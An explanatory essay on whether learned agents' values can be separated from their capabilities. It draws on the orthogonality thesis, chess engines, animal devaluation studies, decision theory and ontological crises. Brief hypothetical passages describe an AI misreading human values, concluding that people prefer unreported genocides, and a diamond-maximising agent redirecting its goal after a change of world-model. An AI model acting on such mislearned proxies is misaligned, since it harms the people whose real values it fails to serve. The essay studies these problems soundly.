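# Are an agent's values separate from its capabilities in learned systems?

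## What it would mean for values and capabilities to be separate

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists commonly describe an agent as a combination of what it wants and how well it understands and acts on the world. This division comes naturally because people who share a goal can differ in skill, and people who share a skill can use it for opposite purposes. Whether it also describes how a brain or a trained neural network works inside is a separate, mostly empirical question. Both acquire much of what they want and can do through learning, often the same learning, without anyone labelling parts of the system as values or capabilities.

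A chess program is probably the clearest example of an agent whose values are separate from its capabilities. It contains the rules of the game, a search routine that works through possible continuations, and an evaluation function that scores positions. WorstFish, a bot on the chess site Lichess, runs the very strong engine Stockfish 14 in order to lose. It has the engine evaluate every legal move for about a tenth of a second, then plays the worst one. The bot keeps everything that makes Stockfish strong but uses it for the opposite goal.

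Or nearly so. When Birchfield (2021), in *A Stockfish that tries to lose every game of chess*, drew other chess programmers' attention to a similar modification, one of them, H G Muller, replied that people who want a losing program go wrong by negating the evaluation. To lose for certain, a player has to make the opponent deliver checkmate, and the opponent may not want to. So the would-be loser should first win nearly all the enemy pieces, leave a king and a few pawns, and then force those to give mate. For much of the game this looks just like playing to win. Another programmer, Uri Blass, posted an example in which White strips an opponent that moves at random, acquires a second queen, and gets itself checkmated on move 65. (A third objected, fairly, that an engine built to lose would not fall for this.)

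A program can therefore play as skilfully to lose as to win, provided that the programmer changes the right part. If he redefines success at the end of the game, the rules and the search carry over unchanged, and so does most of the evaluation early on, since extra material helps with either goal. If he reverses the evaluation instead, the program throws its pieces away, because the scores already reflect the old goal. The programmer can tell these parts apart by reading the source code, but it is much less clear that a rat, a person or a language model has any comparable line to edit.

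### Values, reward and value function

From here on, *values* refers to what an agent favours for its own sake, as shown in its choices across many situations. *Capabilities* are what it can bring about or work out when it tries, so a player who loses on purpose still knows how to play. Capabilities depend heavily on a *world-model*, the agent's internal account of how things are and what leads to what, for example that the left arm of the maze ends in water or that bishops move diagonally.

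Reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error, supplies two more terms that people often confuse with values. *Reward* is the signal that training or biology uses to strengthen behaviour. A *value function* estimates the reward still to come from a given situation. Suppose a chess program gets a reward of 1 for checkmate and 0 for everything else. When it has just sacrificed its queen for a forced mate in three, it has received no reward, but its value function for the position is close to 1. The program doesn't value being a queen down, and the estimate would collapse without the forced mate. A high estimate means that a situation is expected to lead to reward, but the agent may not value the situation itself.

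Reward and values can part company too. Imagine a delivery robot that gets reward whenever it brings a parcel to a red door, in a building where the red door always stands at the end of the corridor. Training strengthens whatever the robot did before the reward came, and heading for red doors earned exactly as much as heading for corridor ends. If someone moves the door, the robot may carry its parcels to a blank wall. The reward was for red doors, and the robot's choices now favour corridor ends. (One could also say that it wants red doors and has a false belief about where they are. That difficulty is real, and the next section takes it up.)

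### Three senses of "separate"

People who disagree about whether values are separate from capabilities are often answering different questions.

Values and capabilities are *separable in principle* if any capability could be combined with any values in some possible agent. The test is to describe such an agent, without having to build it, and check that the description is consistent. They are *separable in structure* if an agent holds its values and its world-model in parts that an experimenter can tell apart and change one at a time. The test is to change one part and see whether the other changes. They are *separable in training* if training can instill one without changing the other. The test is to train one and measure the other before and after.

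A lookup table for chess can have some of these kinds of separation without others. Suppose one table lists a good move for every position, and another lists moves for a player who is trying to lose. Both tables are possible, though impractically large, so for chess the skill and the goal are separable in principle. They are not separate in structure, because neither table has a part that holds the goal, and turning the winning table into a losing one would mean rewriting entries throughout. They could still be separate in training, at least for some lessons, since a teacher could correct the entries for rook endings and the table would still list moves for winning, only better ones.

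A program might store its goal in one file and its map of the world in another, with a training routine that adjusts both files after every game. An engineer can edit either file by hand, but training meant to improve the map also changes the goal. The goal and the map are therefore separable in structure but not in training.

The in-principle sense can also fail on its own. Anyone can turn a thermostat's dial without touching the heater, but no setting of the dial will give the thermostat the goal of fair taxation, because it has no way to represent that goal.

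If an experimenter replaces an agent's values and its skills survive, this shows that the new combination of values and skills is possible in principle. The reverse inference doesn't work, because a brilliant agent with a ridiculous goal could exist whether or not a given trained network stores its goals separately from its capabilities.

### The orthogonality thesis

Separation in the in-principle sense is widely known as the *orthogonality thesis*, a name from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that almost any degree of intelligence could in principle accompany almost any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on one particular island.

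"Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and the orthogonality thesis depends on that definition. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still plan flawlessly, which is all the thesis requires. The thesis covers only "almost" any goal because Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for very complex motivations, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis by describing possible agents with essentially arbitrary goals.

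The thesis has attracted so much attention because of its implications for powerful AI. If values are separate from capabilities, a highly capable system might have any goals at all, and its competence would be no reason to trust them. The separation can also seem like good news, because developers can hope to build a capable system first and give it decent values afterward.

The worry depends on values and capabilities being separate in principle, plus some reason to think that real training might produce a bad combination, whereas the hope depends on their being separate in training, or in structure, in systems that people actually build. Bostrom notes that his orthogonality thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, even for someone who already knew how to build the superintelligence. Someone can therefore fully accept the thesis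 and still expect attempts to set the goal as a separate step to fail.

### Two tests from the laboratory

Neuroscientists were trying to identify the separate parts of minds long before anyone tried this with language models. Two of their methods recur throughout this subject, and both are relevant to separation in structure.

If an injury to region A ruins one ability and spares another, that is only limited evidence that the two are separate, because the ruined ability may simply be more fragile, so that any damage would have affected it first. This worry largely goes away if an injury to region B does the opposite, a pattern called a *double dissociation*. Bechara's *Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge* reports one that is close to the present topic. Patients saw or heard stimuli, some of which were paired with another stimulus that provokes a bodily reaction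 by itself. A patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain learned which stimuli were paired, and could report this, but never developed the bodily reaction to them. A patient with damage to the hippocampus on both sides developed the reaction but did not learn which stimuli were paired. A patient with both kinds of damage acquired neither the reaction nor the knowledge.

That is an impressive result from three people, but it separates factual knowledge from a learned bodily response, which is quite different from a value. *Phase-Synchronized Stimulus Presentation Augments Contingency Knowledge and Affective Evaluation* points out that the usual measure, skin conductance, tracks arousal in general rather than fear specifically. Nobody asked these patients to make choices across many situations.

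In the other method, *revaluation*, the experimenter changes how rewarding something is and then checks whether behaviour adjusts without new learning. This method requires no injury. *Place vs. Response Learning* traces its use as a test for habits to the 1980s and describes the common procedure: an animal learns to work for a food, the experimenter pairs the food with an injection that makes the animal ill, and a later test shows whether the animal still works for the food. An animal that carries on is acting from habit, while one that stops has combined what it had already learned about the action's result with how much it now wants that result.

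Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) ran a recent version of this test in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. They taught 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After basic training, some mice had two days on the final schedule, which delivered the drink at unpredictable intervals, and the rest had seven. Before each test, a mouse could drink as much as it wanted for 45 minutes. On one day it got the flavour it had been earning, and on another day it got the other flavour, to control for fullness. It then had ten minutes with the lever but no drink. The drink had to be withheld because otherwise the mouse could have learned during the test that it was no longer worth having.

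The briefly trained mice pressed much less for the flavour they were sick of. The overtrained mice pressed about equally on both days. When the researchers silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that supports habits, the overtrained mice also pressed less for the flavour they were sick of. It seems these mice had known all along what the lever was for, but their pressing had stopped depending on that knowledge.

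Manusky and colleagues also ran the reverse test. This time the drink arrived by itself every 20 seconds, and any press restarted the wait. The mice had as much reason to want the drink as before, but the way to get it had changed. Overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks. Their habit had made them as insensitive to a new fact as to a new preference, so it is hard to treat a habit as purely a matter of one or the other.

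If behaviour fails to adjust after revaluation, the experimenter may never have changed the value. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that this has happened in studies of people. Earlier experimenters had fed volunteers a snack until they were tired of it, found that many kept pressing keys to earn more of it, and concluded that habits had formed after a single day. But the volunteers knew that they wouldn't have to eat the snacks they earned right away. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead, so that the devalued outcome now cost the participant something. Most of their 107 students adjusted. Those who didn't tended to be people on whom the devaluation had worked poorly, and some had misunderstood the instructions. The team found the same pattern when it reanalysed the earlier data. Experimenters studying artificial systems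 should likewise check that an agent's values changed before concluding that its behaviour doesn't depend on them.

### How language models are trained

A neural network consists mostly of *weights*, numbers that determine how strongly its units influence one another. In an ordinary language model, the weights don't change after training. When the network receives a text, it uses the weights to compute other numbers, called *activations*, layer by layer, and these vary with the input. Roughly, the weights store what the network has learned and the activations represent the input it is currently processing, but nothing in either is labeled as a fact or a goal.

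Training a language model starts with *pretraining*. The network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct continuations slightly more likely. The network learns grammar, chemistry and chess openings this way, as well as how people with all sorts of aims talk and choose, since they wrote the text.

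*Post-training* then shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning (*SFT*), the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In direct preference optimisation (*DPO*), it gets pairs of answers, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, while a penalty discourages the model from moving far from where it began. In reinforcement learning (*RL*), the model writes its own answers, which are scored by a person, another model, or a program that checks whether the code runs, and training reinforces the ones that score well. Developers use all of these methods to teach manners and principles as well as skills, and in the standard set-up the methods all adjust the same weights that pretraining produced. If developers train values in a separate step, that step is separate in time, but finding out whether it is separate in any other way requires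 an experiment.

Researchers have two basic tools for studying a network's internals. A *probe* is a small model trained to read some quantity from the network's activations, such as which of two options the network is about to prefer. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. *Steering* tests whether the network uses it by adding a chosen direction to the activations while the network runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. If one direction changed a network's preferences but not its factual answers, and another did the reverse, the result would be comparable to the findings from Bechara's patients.

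Unlike a mouse, a language model can speak as many different characters, because it learned from many writers. The character it is acting as at a given moment is its *persona*, which by default is a helpful assistant. The same weights can produce a cautious pharmacist and a poisoner who both use the same knowledge of chemistry. So when we measure what "the model" values, we are mainly measuring the values of the persona that was speaking, and another persona from the same network may give different answers.

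## Whether behaviour alone can tell beliefs from desires

A delivery robot that carries its parcels to a blank wall at the end of a corridor may want to reach corridor ends, or it may want to reach red doors and be mistaken about where they are. Both explanations predict the same trip. An observer can defend either one for a long time, because almost any action can be explained by combining a sensible desire with strange enough beliefs, or sensible beliefs with a strange enough desire. If no amount of observation can settle such cases, a record of an agent's choices won't show whether its values are separate from its world-model.

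### Hume and the besire

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and if he cared about nothing the total would affect, he would have no use for it. Desires don't describe anything. Being angry, like being thirsty or over five feet tall, makes no claim about the world, so no fact can contradict it. Hume concluded that someone who would rather see the world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger has made no error of reasoning. Facts can still change what people want as a means to something else. Hume stops longing for a fruit once he learns that it tastes bad, but he likes good-tasting fruit as much as ever.

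If no belief requires any particular desire, a mind could combine any beliefs with any desires. This is close to saying that beliefs and desires are separable in principle.

Philosophers now usually describe the difference between beliefs and desires as one of *direction of fit*, an idea that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe. A belief is like a thermometer reading, which is wrong if it doesn't match the temperature of the room. A desire is like a thermostat setting. If the room is colder than the setting, the heater should come on, but nothing is wrong with the setting. Michael Smith turned this into a test that an observer could apply. Faced with evidence that something is not so, a person tends to lose the belief that it is so but keep the desire that it be so. An observer could test the robot by showing it that the red door has moved and seeing whether it turns around.

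Some philosophers doubt that every state of mind must be either a belief or a desire. J. E. J. Altham coined the word *besire* for a state with the directions of fit of both, and *A State of Besire* (2021) offers hope as an example. A novelist whose self-published book has sold 20 copies can want the Nobel Prize without making any mistake, but if he hopes for it, his hope is groundless in the way a belief can be. Hope also outlasts evidence that would end a belief. An employee whose boss has refused him a raise stops believing he will get one, but may go on hoping until the next payslip.

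Smith answers all such examples by saying that each is a combination of a belief and a desire. *A State of Besire* replies with two lottery ticket holders, Alex and Vera, who would both like to win and think it unlikely. Alex hopes to win and Vera doesn't, so hope must be more than that belief and desire. This may be right, but Alex also keeps daydreaming about the money. The daydreaming might be the difference between them, and it isn't obviously a besire.

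*Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* defends the bolder view that wanting to do something just is believing that one has a reason to do it. On this view, a man who has lost his scarf and believes this gives him a reason to buy another thereby wants to buy one. The same mental state can be both a belief that should fit the world and a desire that the world should fit, because the two concern different propositions. As a belief, it should match the facts about whether he has a reason to buy a scarf, and as a desire, it is satisfied when he buys one. If this view is right, no experimenter could remove the desire and leave that belief in place, so the two would not be structurally separable. This would apply only to beliefs about reasons, so his belief that the shop on the corner sells scarves could still be stored separately and change without the desire changing.

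Behaviour does little to settle whether a belief can move someone to act without a desire. Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999) describes a department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is your friend and a pleasure to work with. Meane is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy, and you vote for him because you believe it would be good to hire him. Opponents of Hume conclude that a belief has moved you against all your desires. Lewis answers that some desires are cold, and that you wanted to hire the best candidate even though the prospect gave you no pleasure. You would cast the same vote on either account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes a similar disagreement over a student who leaves law school after discovering a love of carpentry. Either she enrolled because she falsely believed she wanted to be a lawyer, or she did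 want to be one until she found out what it involved.

### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Lewis instead used mathematics to argue against the thesis that a rational agent desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Let V(A) be how desirable she finds A, on a scale from 0 to 1, let P be her degree of belief, and let Å (pronounced "A-halo") be the proposition that A would be good. The thesis is then V(A) = P(Å).

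*Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) sets out the simplest version of David Lewis's argument against the Desire-as-Belief thesis, which says that an agent desires A exactly as much as she believes Å, the proposition that A would be good. The argument also assumes Invariance, the premise that learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. If the thesis holds both before and after she learns A, her confidence in Å must stay the same, so P(Å) = P(Å given A). In other words, she must treat the truth of A as irrelevant to whether A would be good.

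Ordinary learning can break this condition. Suppose A is "Neiss gets the job", Å is "it would be good for Neiss to get the job", and she gives probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations of A and Å being true or false. A colleague then tells her that at least one of the two is true. That eliminates one combination and leaves the other three with 1/3 each. Her confidence in Å rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but her confidence in Å *given A* is still 1/2. The two were equal before the conversation, as the condition requires, and they now differ even though she made no mistake in reasoning. Lewis concluded that the thesis was false.

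Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance instead. Lewis was working within Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, where the desirability of a proposition is usually understood as how welcome the news of its truth would be. Something a person already knows can't be welcome news to her. A draft of their paper, *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), gives the example of surviving the day. Someone who is almost sure to survive won't be excited to hear that she will, but would be devastated to hear that she won't. As she becomes certain of a proposition, its desirability moves towards neutral, so Lewis's argument fails.

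The draft also explains why the simple thesis fails anyway. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are nearly certain that saving Ann would be good, and you want to save both about twice as much as you want to save her alone. But you can't be twice as certain that saving both would be good, because you were already nearly certain about saving Ann. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that rational people desire things in proportion to their *expected* goodness, which allows for many degrees of goodness. He argued that Hume's followers and opponents should both accept this. So Lewis did not show that rational desires must be independent of beliefs about what is good.

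### One policy, many planners and goals

The same problem arises in practice in machine learning, when researchers try to infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent behaviour as a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation. They explain a policy using a reward function, which scores actions, and a *planner*, which turns those scores into a policy. The reward function here represents the agent's values, not a training signal. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes.

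WorstFish, the bot that plays whichever move Stockfish scores lowest, shows how badly behaviour alone can fail to tell beliefs from desires. If Stockfish gives a move the same score every time it evaluates it, at least three pairs of beliefs and desires fit everything the bot does.

| What the bot wants | How it chooses | What it plays |
|---|---|---|
| To lose (Stockfish's scores with the sign reversed) | Rationally, taking the highest score | Stockfish's worst move |
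| To win (Stockfish's own scores) | Anti-rationally, taking the lowest score | Stockfish's worst move |
| Nothing (every move scores zero) | By a fixed rule that ignores the scores | Stockfish's worst move |

Watching more games would not show whether the bot is trying to win or to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the complete policy and can predict every action, and they show that *any* reward function fits it, given a suitable planner. Someone who wants to help the bot should suggest better moves if it is trying to win, but help it lose if that is its goal. Whatever the helper does, there is some goal that fits all the evidence and under which the helper's regret, or shortfall from the best possible result, is at least half the worst possible.

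Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the third account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. A list of moves for every chess position would be absurdly long, but the program can replace it with the instruction "run Stockfish and take the worst move" and add that the bot wants nothing. This is about as short as the sensible account because it reuses nearly all of that account's code. The same is true for any agent. Every pair of planner and reward function yields a policy, and a few lines of code turn that policy into a pair like the third account, so such pairs are always close to the shortest available. The rational and anti-rational accounts are also almost equally simple, since they differ only by two minus signs.

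With people, the sensible account is probably more complex than some of its rivals, because it has to specify where people go wrong and by how much. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Calling this a bias requires a claim about what they would have paid without it, which their behaviour doesn't reveal. Cultures also disagree about what is irrational, and the same person judges it differently on different occasions.

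Armstrong and Mindermann present this last part as a conjecture, because nobody can define "sensible" precisely. But they prove that the silly pairs are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name, but they would already need to know which pair that is.

### Trading probability for desirability

All this ambiguity comes from not knowing how well the agent chooses, but another kind remains even for a perfectly rational agent. In Jeffrey's theory, often called the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, an agent ranks propositions by desirability, and a proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Quite different combinations of probability and desirability can produce the same ranking. Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in passing in *Desire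 Beyond Belief* that, strictly speaking, no agent in this theory has a single value function.

Suppose someone thinks that tomorrow is equally likely to be fine or wet, and gives fine weather a desirability of 1 and wet weather −1. Now replace her numbers using these formulas:

P′ = P(1 + V/2)  and  V′ = V/(1 + V/2)

| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Wet | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |

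The new probabilities still add up to 1, and the average desirability is still 0, since 3/4 × 2/3 is 1/2 and 1/4 × −2 is −1/2. News of fine weather still ranks above no news, and no news above news of rain. A person with the original numbers thinks fine weather and rain equally likely, and dreads rain as much as she would welcome the sun. A person with the new numbers has the same preferences, but she is fairly confident of sunshine and dreads rain three times as much as she would welcome the sun.

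The ranking is preserved with any number of states, not just two, as long as 1 + V/2 stays positive. The formulas leave the product of probability and desirability unchanged, and the new probability is the old one plus half of that product. This product and the probability both add up across mutually exclusive events, so the formulas also work for any combination of states. A higher V always gives a higher V′ under the same condition, so the order of propositions doesn't change.

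A longer example comes from *probability is real and value is complex*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A traveller must go left or right without knowing which of two equally likely worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (worth 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a nice village (1/2) and the left path to a swamp (−1/2). If she gives each combination of path and world a probability of 1/4, going left averages 1/4 and going right −1/4. Under the formulas above, these become 2/9 and −2/7, so she still goes left. But she now gives Left World a probability of 2/3 if she goes left and only 2/7 if she goes right, as though her choice of path were evidence about which world she is in.

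The post concludes that probability and utility are meaningless in isolation. That seems too strong. The example shows that her *preferences* don't determine her probabilities, but she might have those probabilities for reasons unrelated to preference, and use them for other things too.

### Assumptions that restore a unique answer

One could rule out the second set of numbers by insisting that the traveller's choice gives her no evidence about which world she is in. Leonard Savage's decision theory excludes this kind of mixing more generally. It assumes *state-independent utility*, which means that an outcome is worth the same whatever state of the world it comes in. Bets then reveal beliefs, because someone who prefers £10 if tomorrow is fine to £10 if it is wet must think fine weather is more likely.

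This works only if £10 is worth the same to her in both kinds of weather. A football supporter who refuses to bet against his own team may expect it to win, or he may value money less after a defeat. One commenter on *probability is real and value is complex* points out that traders who price derivatives exploit this ambiguity deliberately. They use "risk-neutral" probabilities, which include how much more a payment is worth in bad times than in good. State-independent utility is often a reasonable assumption, but an observer can't infer it from choices alone.

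The probabilities also become unique if the agent's desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because any such mixing would then make some probability negative. It is hard to imagine an experiment that could show that a real agent's desirabilities have no limits.

Researchers usually rule out the silly planners by assuming that the agent is at least partly rational. Many assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, with some random noise, which eliminates the anti-rational planner and the one that ignores its goal. But people also make the same mistakes repeatedly. A smoker may know that she has very good reasons to quit and still not quit. Under the noise assumption, every cigarette is further evidence that she wants to smoke. Some researchers therefore add particular biases to the model, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate these together with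 the person's goals, which helps if they have picked the right biases.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions*. They point out that people must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being foolish.

Varied environments also help if we assume some rationality. If an agent always chooses optimally, watching it in enough different environments reveals its goals, apart from changes of scale that don't affect its choices. If the red door is in plain view halfway down the corridor, a rational robot that wants red doors will stop there. Without the assumption of rationality, a robot that rolls past the door might still want it but be bad at changing course. New corridors can't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because a complete policy already specifies what the robot does in every possible corridor.

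Behaviour alone did not show why the overtrained mice in Manusky and colleagues' study pressed the lever. The mice might still have wanted the drink, forgotten what the lever did, or stopped using what they knew. The best evidence for the third explanation came from inside the brain.

### What looking inside adds

Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to illustrate the value of looking inside an agent. Alice has a full house, and only one possible hand of Bob's could beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and think, going by the odds, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Her desires and beliefs are opposite in these two explanations, but both would lead her to call.

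Knowing her algorithm would settle the question. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and brains have no named variables.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly distinguishes between inferring an AI system's beliefs and desires from its behaviour and inferring them from its internal mechanisms. Researchers have looked for internal signals of preference in language models and for a common scale of value in the brain, though it is disputed whether brains compute one.

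Even complete access to a system may not settle which part to call its goal. Read literally, WorstFish's method matches the second row of the table, because it works out how good each move is for winning and then picks the worst. Most people would still say that the bot is trying to lose, since that description makes it good at what it does. Under either description, a programmer can make the bot play to win by changing a single instruction, so its parts are structurally separate whichever one is called the goal.

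A lookup table of WorstFish's moves would play exactly the same games, and both ambiguities would apply to it equally, but it would have no such instruction to change. The same behaviour can therefore come from a system with separate parts or from one without them. Behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires, which limits what an observer can infer from it but is no evidence that a brain or a neural network lacks such parts.

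## How goals depend on the concepts they are stated in

Whether WorstFish's goal is to win or to lose, it is defined in terms of checkmate. The rules of chess fix what checkmate means, so more play cannot change it. Other agents have goals about food, money or other people, and their concepts of these things can change as they learn.

This is the basis of an argument that values can't be wholly independent of a world-model. It has three premises:

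1. A goal is a goal *for* something, so it has content.
2. The agent has to represent that content with concepts from its world-model.
3. Those concepts can change as the agent learns.

Learning can therefore change what a goal refers to, even if nobody edits the goal itself. This happens only when learning changes the concepts the goal is stated in. A shopper who wants bread and finds out that the bakery shuts at four has a new belief but the same concept of bread, so the goal still refers to the same thing.

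The second premise implies that some goals require a minimum of understanding, so it already limits how separate values and capabilities can be in principle. The thermostat, for example, can't have the goal of fair taxation. But this is only a lower limit, similar to the exceptions Bostrom allows to the orthogonality thesis, because an agent can have the concept of taxation without wanting taxes to be fair.

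The full argument bears more on whether values and capabilities are separate in structure and in training. If a program's goal file contains "go to place 17", renumbering the places in its separate map file changes where the program goes. If training rewrites the map, training on facts alone can change the goal.

### An agent that wants diamonds

*Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, describes a hypothetical agent that wants to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent's programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, so the world-model they give it treats atoms as objects without parts. Each atom has a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The agent's goal is to maximise the number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly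 four other type-6 objects. This goal works well until experiments show that atoms have parts.

What the agent does next depends on how its programmers built it. If it can only consider hypotheses in which everything is made of indivisible atoms, its simplest explanation for the experiments is that an enormous computer, itself made of such atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to its camera. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation. Arbital's article points out that an agent that believed in nuclei but cared only about carbon without parts would behave the same way, so an observer could attribute the behavior to either the agent's beliefs or its desires.

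The agent might instead adopt the new physics and keep its goal as written. Its model would then contain protons, neutrons and electrons, but nothing of type 6. The count would be zero whatever the agent did, so it would have no reason to prefer one action to another. The agent might also break down. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes a hypothetical robot that collects loose change around the house until a prankster upgrades its world-model to particle physics. The robot's goal takes everyday objects as input, so the software crashes when it gets particles instead.

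It seems more sensible to decide that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding*. But the old goal includes no instruction to do this, because "type 6" was a label in a model that the agent has given up, and the programmers never wrote a rule for replacing it.

Even after rebinding, the agent has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as type 6. Carbon-14 has six protons, like the common kind of carbon, but two more neutrons, so it forms the same bonds but weighs more. It counts if type 6 meant "atoms that bond like this", but not if the meaning also included weight. The agent may never have met a case where the difference mattered. Carbon-14 also decays into nitrogen, about half of it in 5,700 years, so a diamond made from it won't stay a diamond. The goal doesn't specify whether the diamonds have to last, either.

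Learning more physics won't settle these questions. Arbital compares them to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone could know everything about a chimpanzee's brain, including which human abilities it lacks, and still have to decide how much to care about the animal.

### Translating a goal from one model to another

The name *ontological crisis* for this kind of trouble comes from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's *ontology* is its account of what sorts of things and states there are. De Blanc's proposal is to translate backwards. The agent doesn't restate its goal in the new terms. It works out which old state each new state corresponds to, and gives the new state the old one's score. A new state may correspond partly to several old ones, so its score is a weighted average:

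U′(s) = Σ φ(o, s) × U(o)

Here U(o) is the old score of an old state o, φ(o, s) is the weight that matches the new state s to o, and the sum runs over all old states. For each new state, the weights add up to 1.

The difficult part is choosing the weights. De Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model be used to predict what happens in the other. For example, to predict the effect of moving left in the new model, one could translate the present state into the old model, apply the old model's rule for moving left, and translate the result back. The best maps make these predictions, and predictions of what the agent will see, as accurate as possible in both directions.

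De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can step left or right, sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to be at the right end. It then learns that there are five places. In the best of ten runs, a simple search matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and each place next to an end to its counterpart. It split the new middle place about evenly between the two old middle places. The right end kept its score of 1 and everything else stayed at 0, which is surely what the agent should want.

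That goal was easy to translate, since the right end is visibly different from everywhere else. Suppose the agent had instead wanted to be in the third place from the left. With four places, this is also the second from the right, but with five, these are different places. De Blanc's weights give the second place from the right a score of 1 and the third from the left a score of about 0.5. This is reasonable, since the weights reflect where each step leads and the second place from the right is still one step from the right end. But the original goal fits both places equally well, and the preference for one comes from the method of translation.

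De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It is too slow for large models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a similar translation between features instead of states, in which every feature of one model must be a weighted sum of features of the other.

### The pointers problem

A goal can be hard to translate even if the agent learns nothing new. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) starts from the fact that people care mostly about *latent variables*, which a world-model infers rather than observes directly. We can observe a friend's smile or cheerful voice, but we have to infer their happiness, and most of us want our friends to be happy, not just to look happy. Someone could want ghosts to be happy in the same way, and since there are no ghosts, it is unclear what anyone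 who wanted to help that person should do.

The *pointers problem* is to find what in the world, or in another agent's model, corresponds to the latent variables that someone's values are about, if anything does. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds with mass graves low, but misses a genocide when the pictures don't show it. The AI concludes that people prefer unreported genocides to reported ones. It has learned what affects the person's *estimate* of how good a world is. To do better, it would have to know what the person was trying to estimate. That is a variable in the person's model of the world, and the AI may not share that model.

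So a list of scores is not enough to copy values from one agent to another. The second agent also needs the concepts being scored, or close counterparts of them. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when an agent can be sure that a counterpart exists. In its setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of observations but may explain them with different latent variables, each of which accounts for all the statistical dependence between the two sets. Alice can be sure that her variable is computable from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if she could work out her variable's value from either set alone.

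Temperature meets this condition. Two well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so Alice can determine it from either one. Once she knows it, she can learn nothing more about one portion from the details of the other. The condition is necessary because Bob might use either the first set of observations or the second as his variable, and Alice's variable has to be computable from each.

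Some sets of observations have no variable that meets the condition, even approximately. The guarantee also applies only to observations that both agents predict in the same way. A chemist in 1900 and a physicist today would agree about whether diamond scratches glass, but they would disagree about whether all carbon atoms weigh nearly the same, and that disagreement causes the problem with carbon-14.

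Training does not reliably give a network the variables that its environment has. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) tested this for three systems that learn a compressed model of their surroundings and use it for control tasks. High reward did not guarantee that the learned model followed the real dynamics, particularly when the systems learned from pixels. A network can therefore be good at its task while its internal variables differ from the ones an engineer would name. If it has goals defined in terms of its internal variables, those goals may not be about what the engineer thinks.

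### New reference or new wants

When the diamond agent switches from "type 6" to "nuclei with six protons", its goal refers to diamonds in a new way, but it still wants the same stones. If it started making graphite for its own sake, it would want something different. One rough test is whether the agent gives the same ranking as before to fully described situations that it could already describe before the switch. If it does, only the way its goal refers to diamonds has changed. The descriptions have to be full because an agent that throws away a stone after learning that it is glass has changed neither its values nor its concept of diamond. The test doesn't cover cases like carbon-14, which the old agent had no way to rank.

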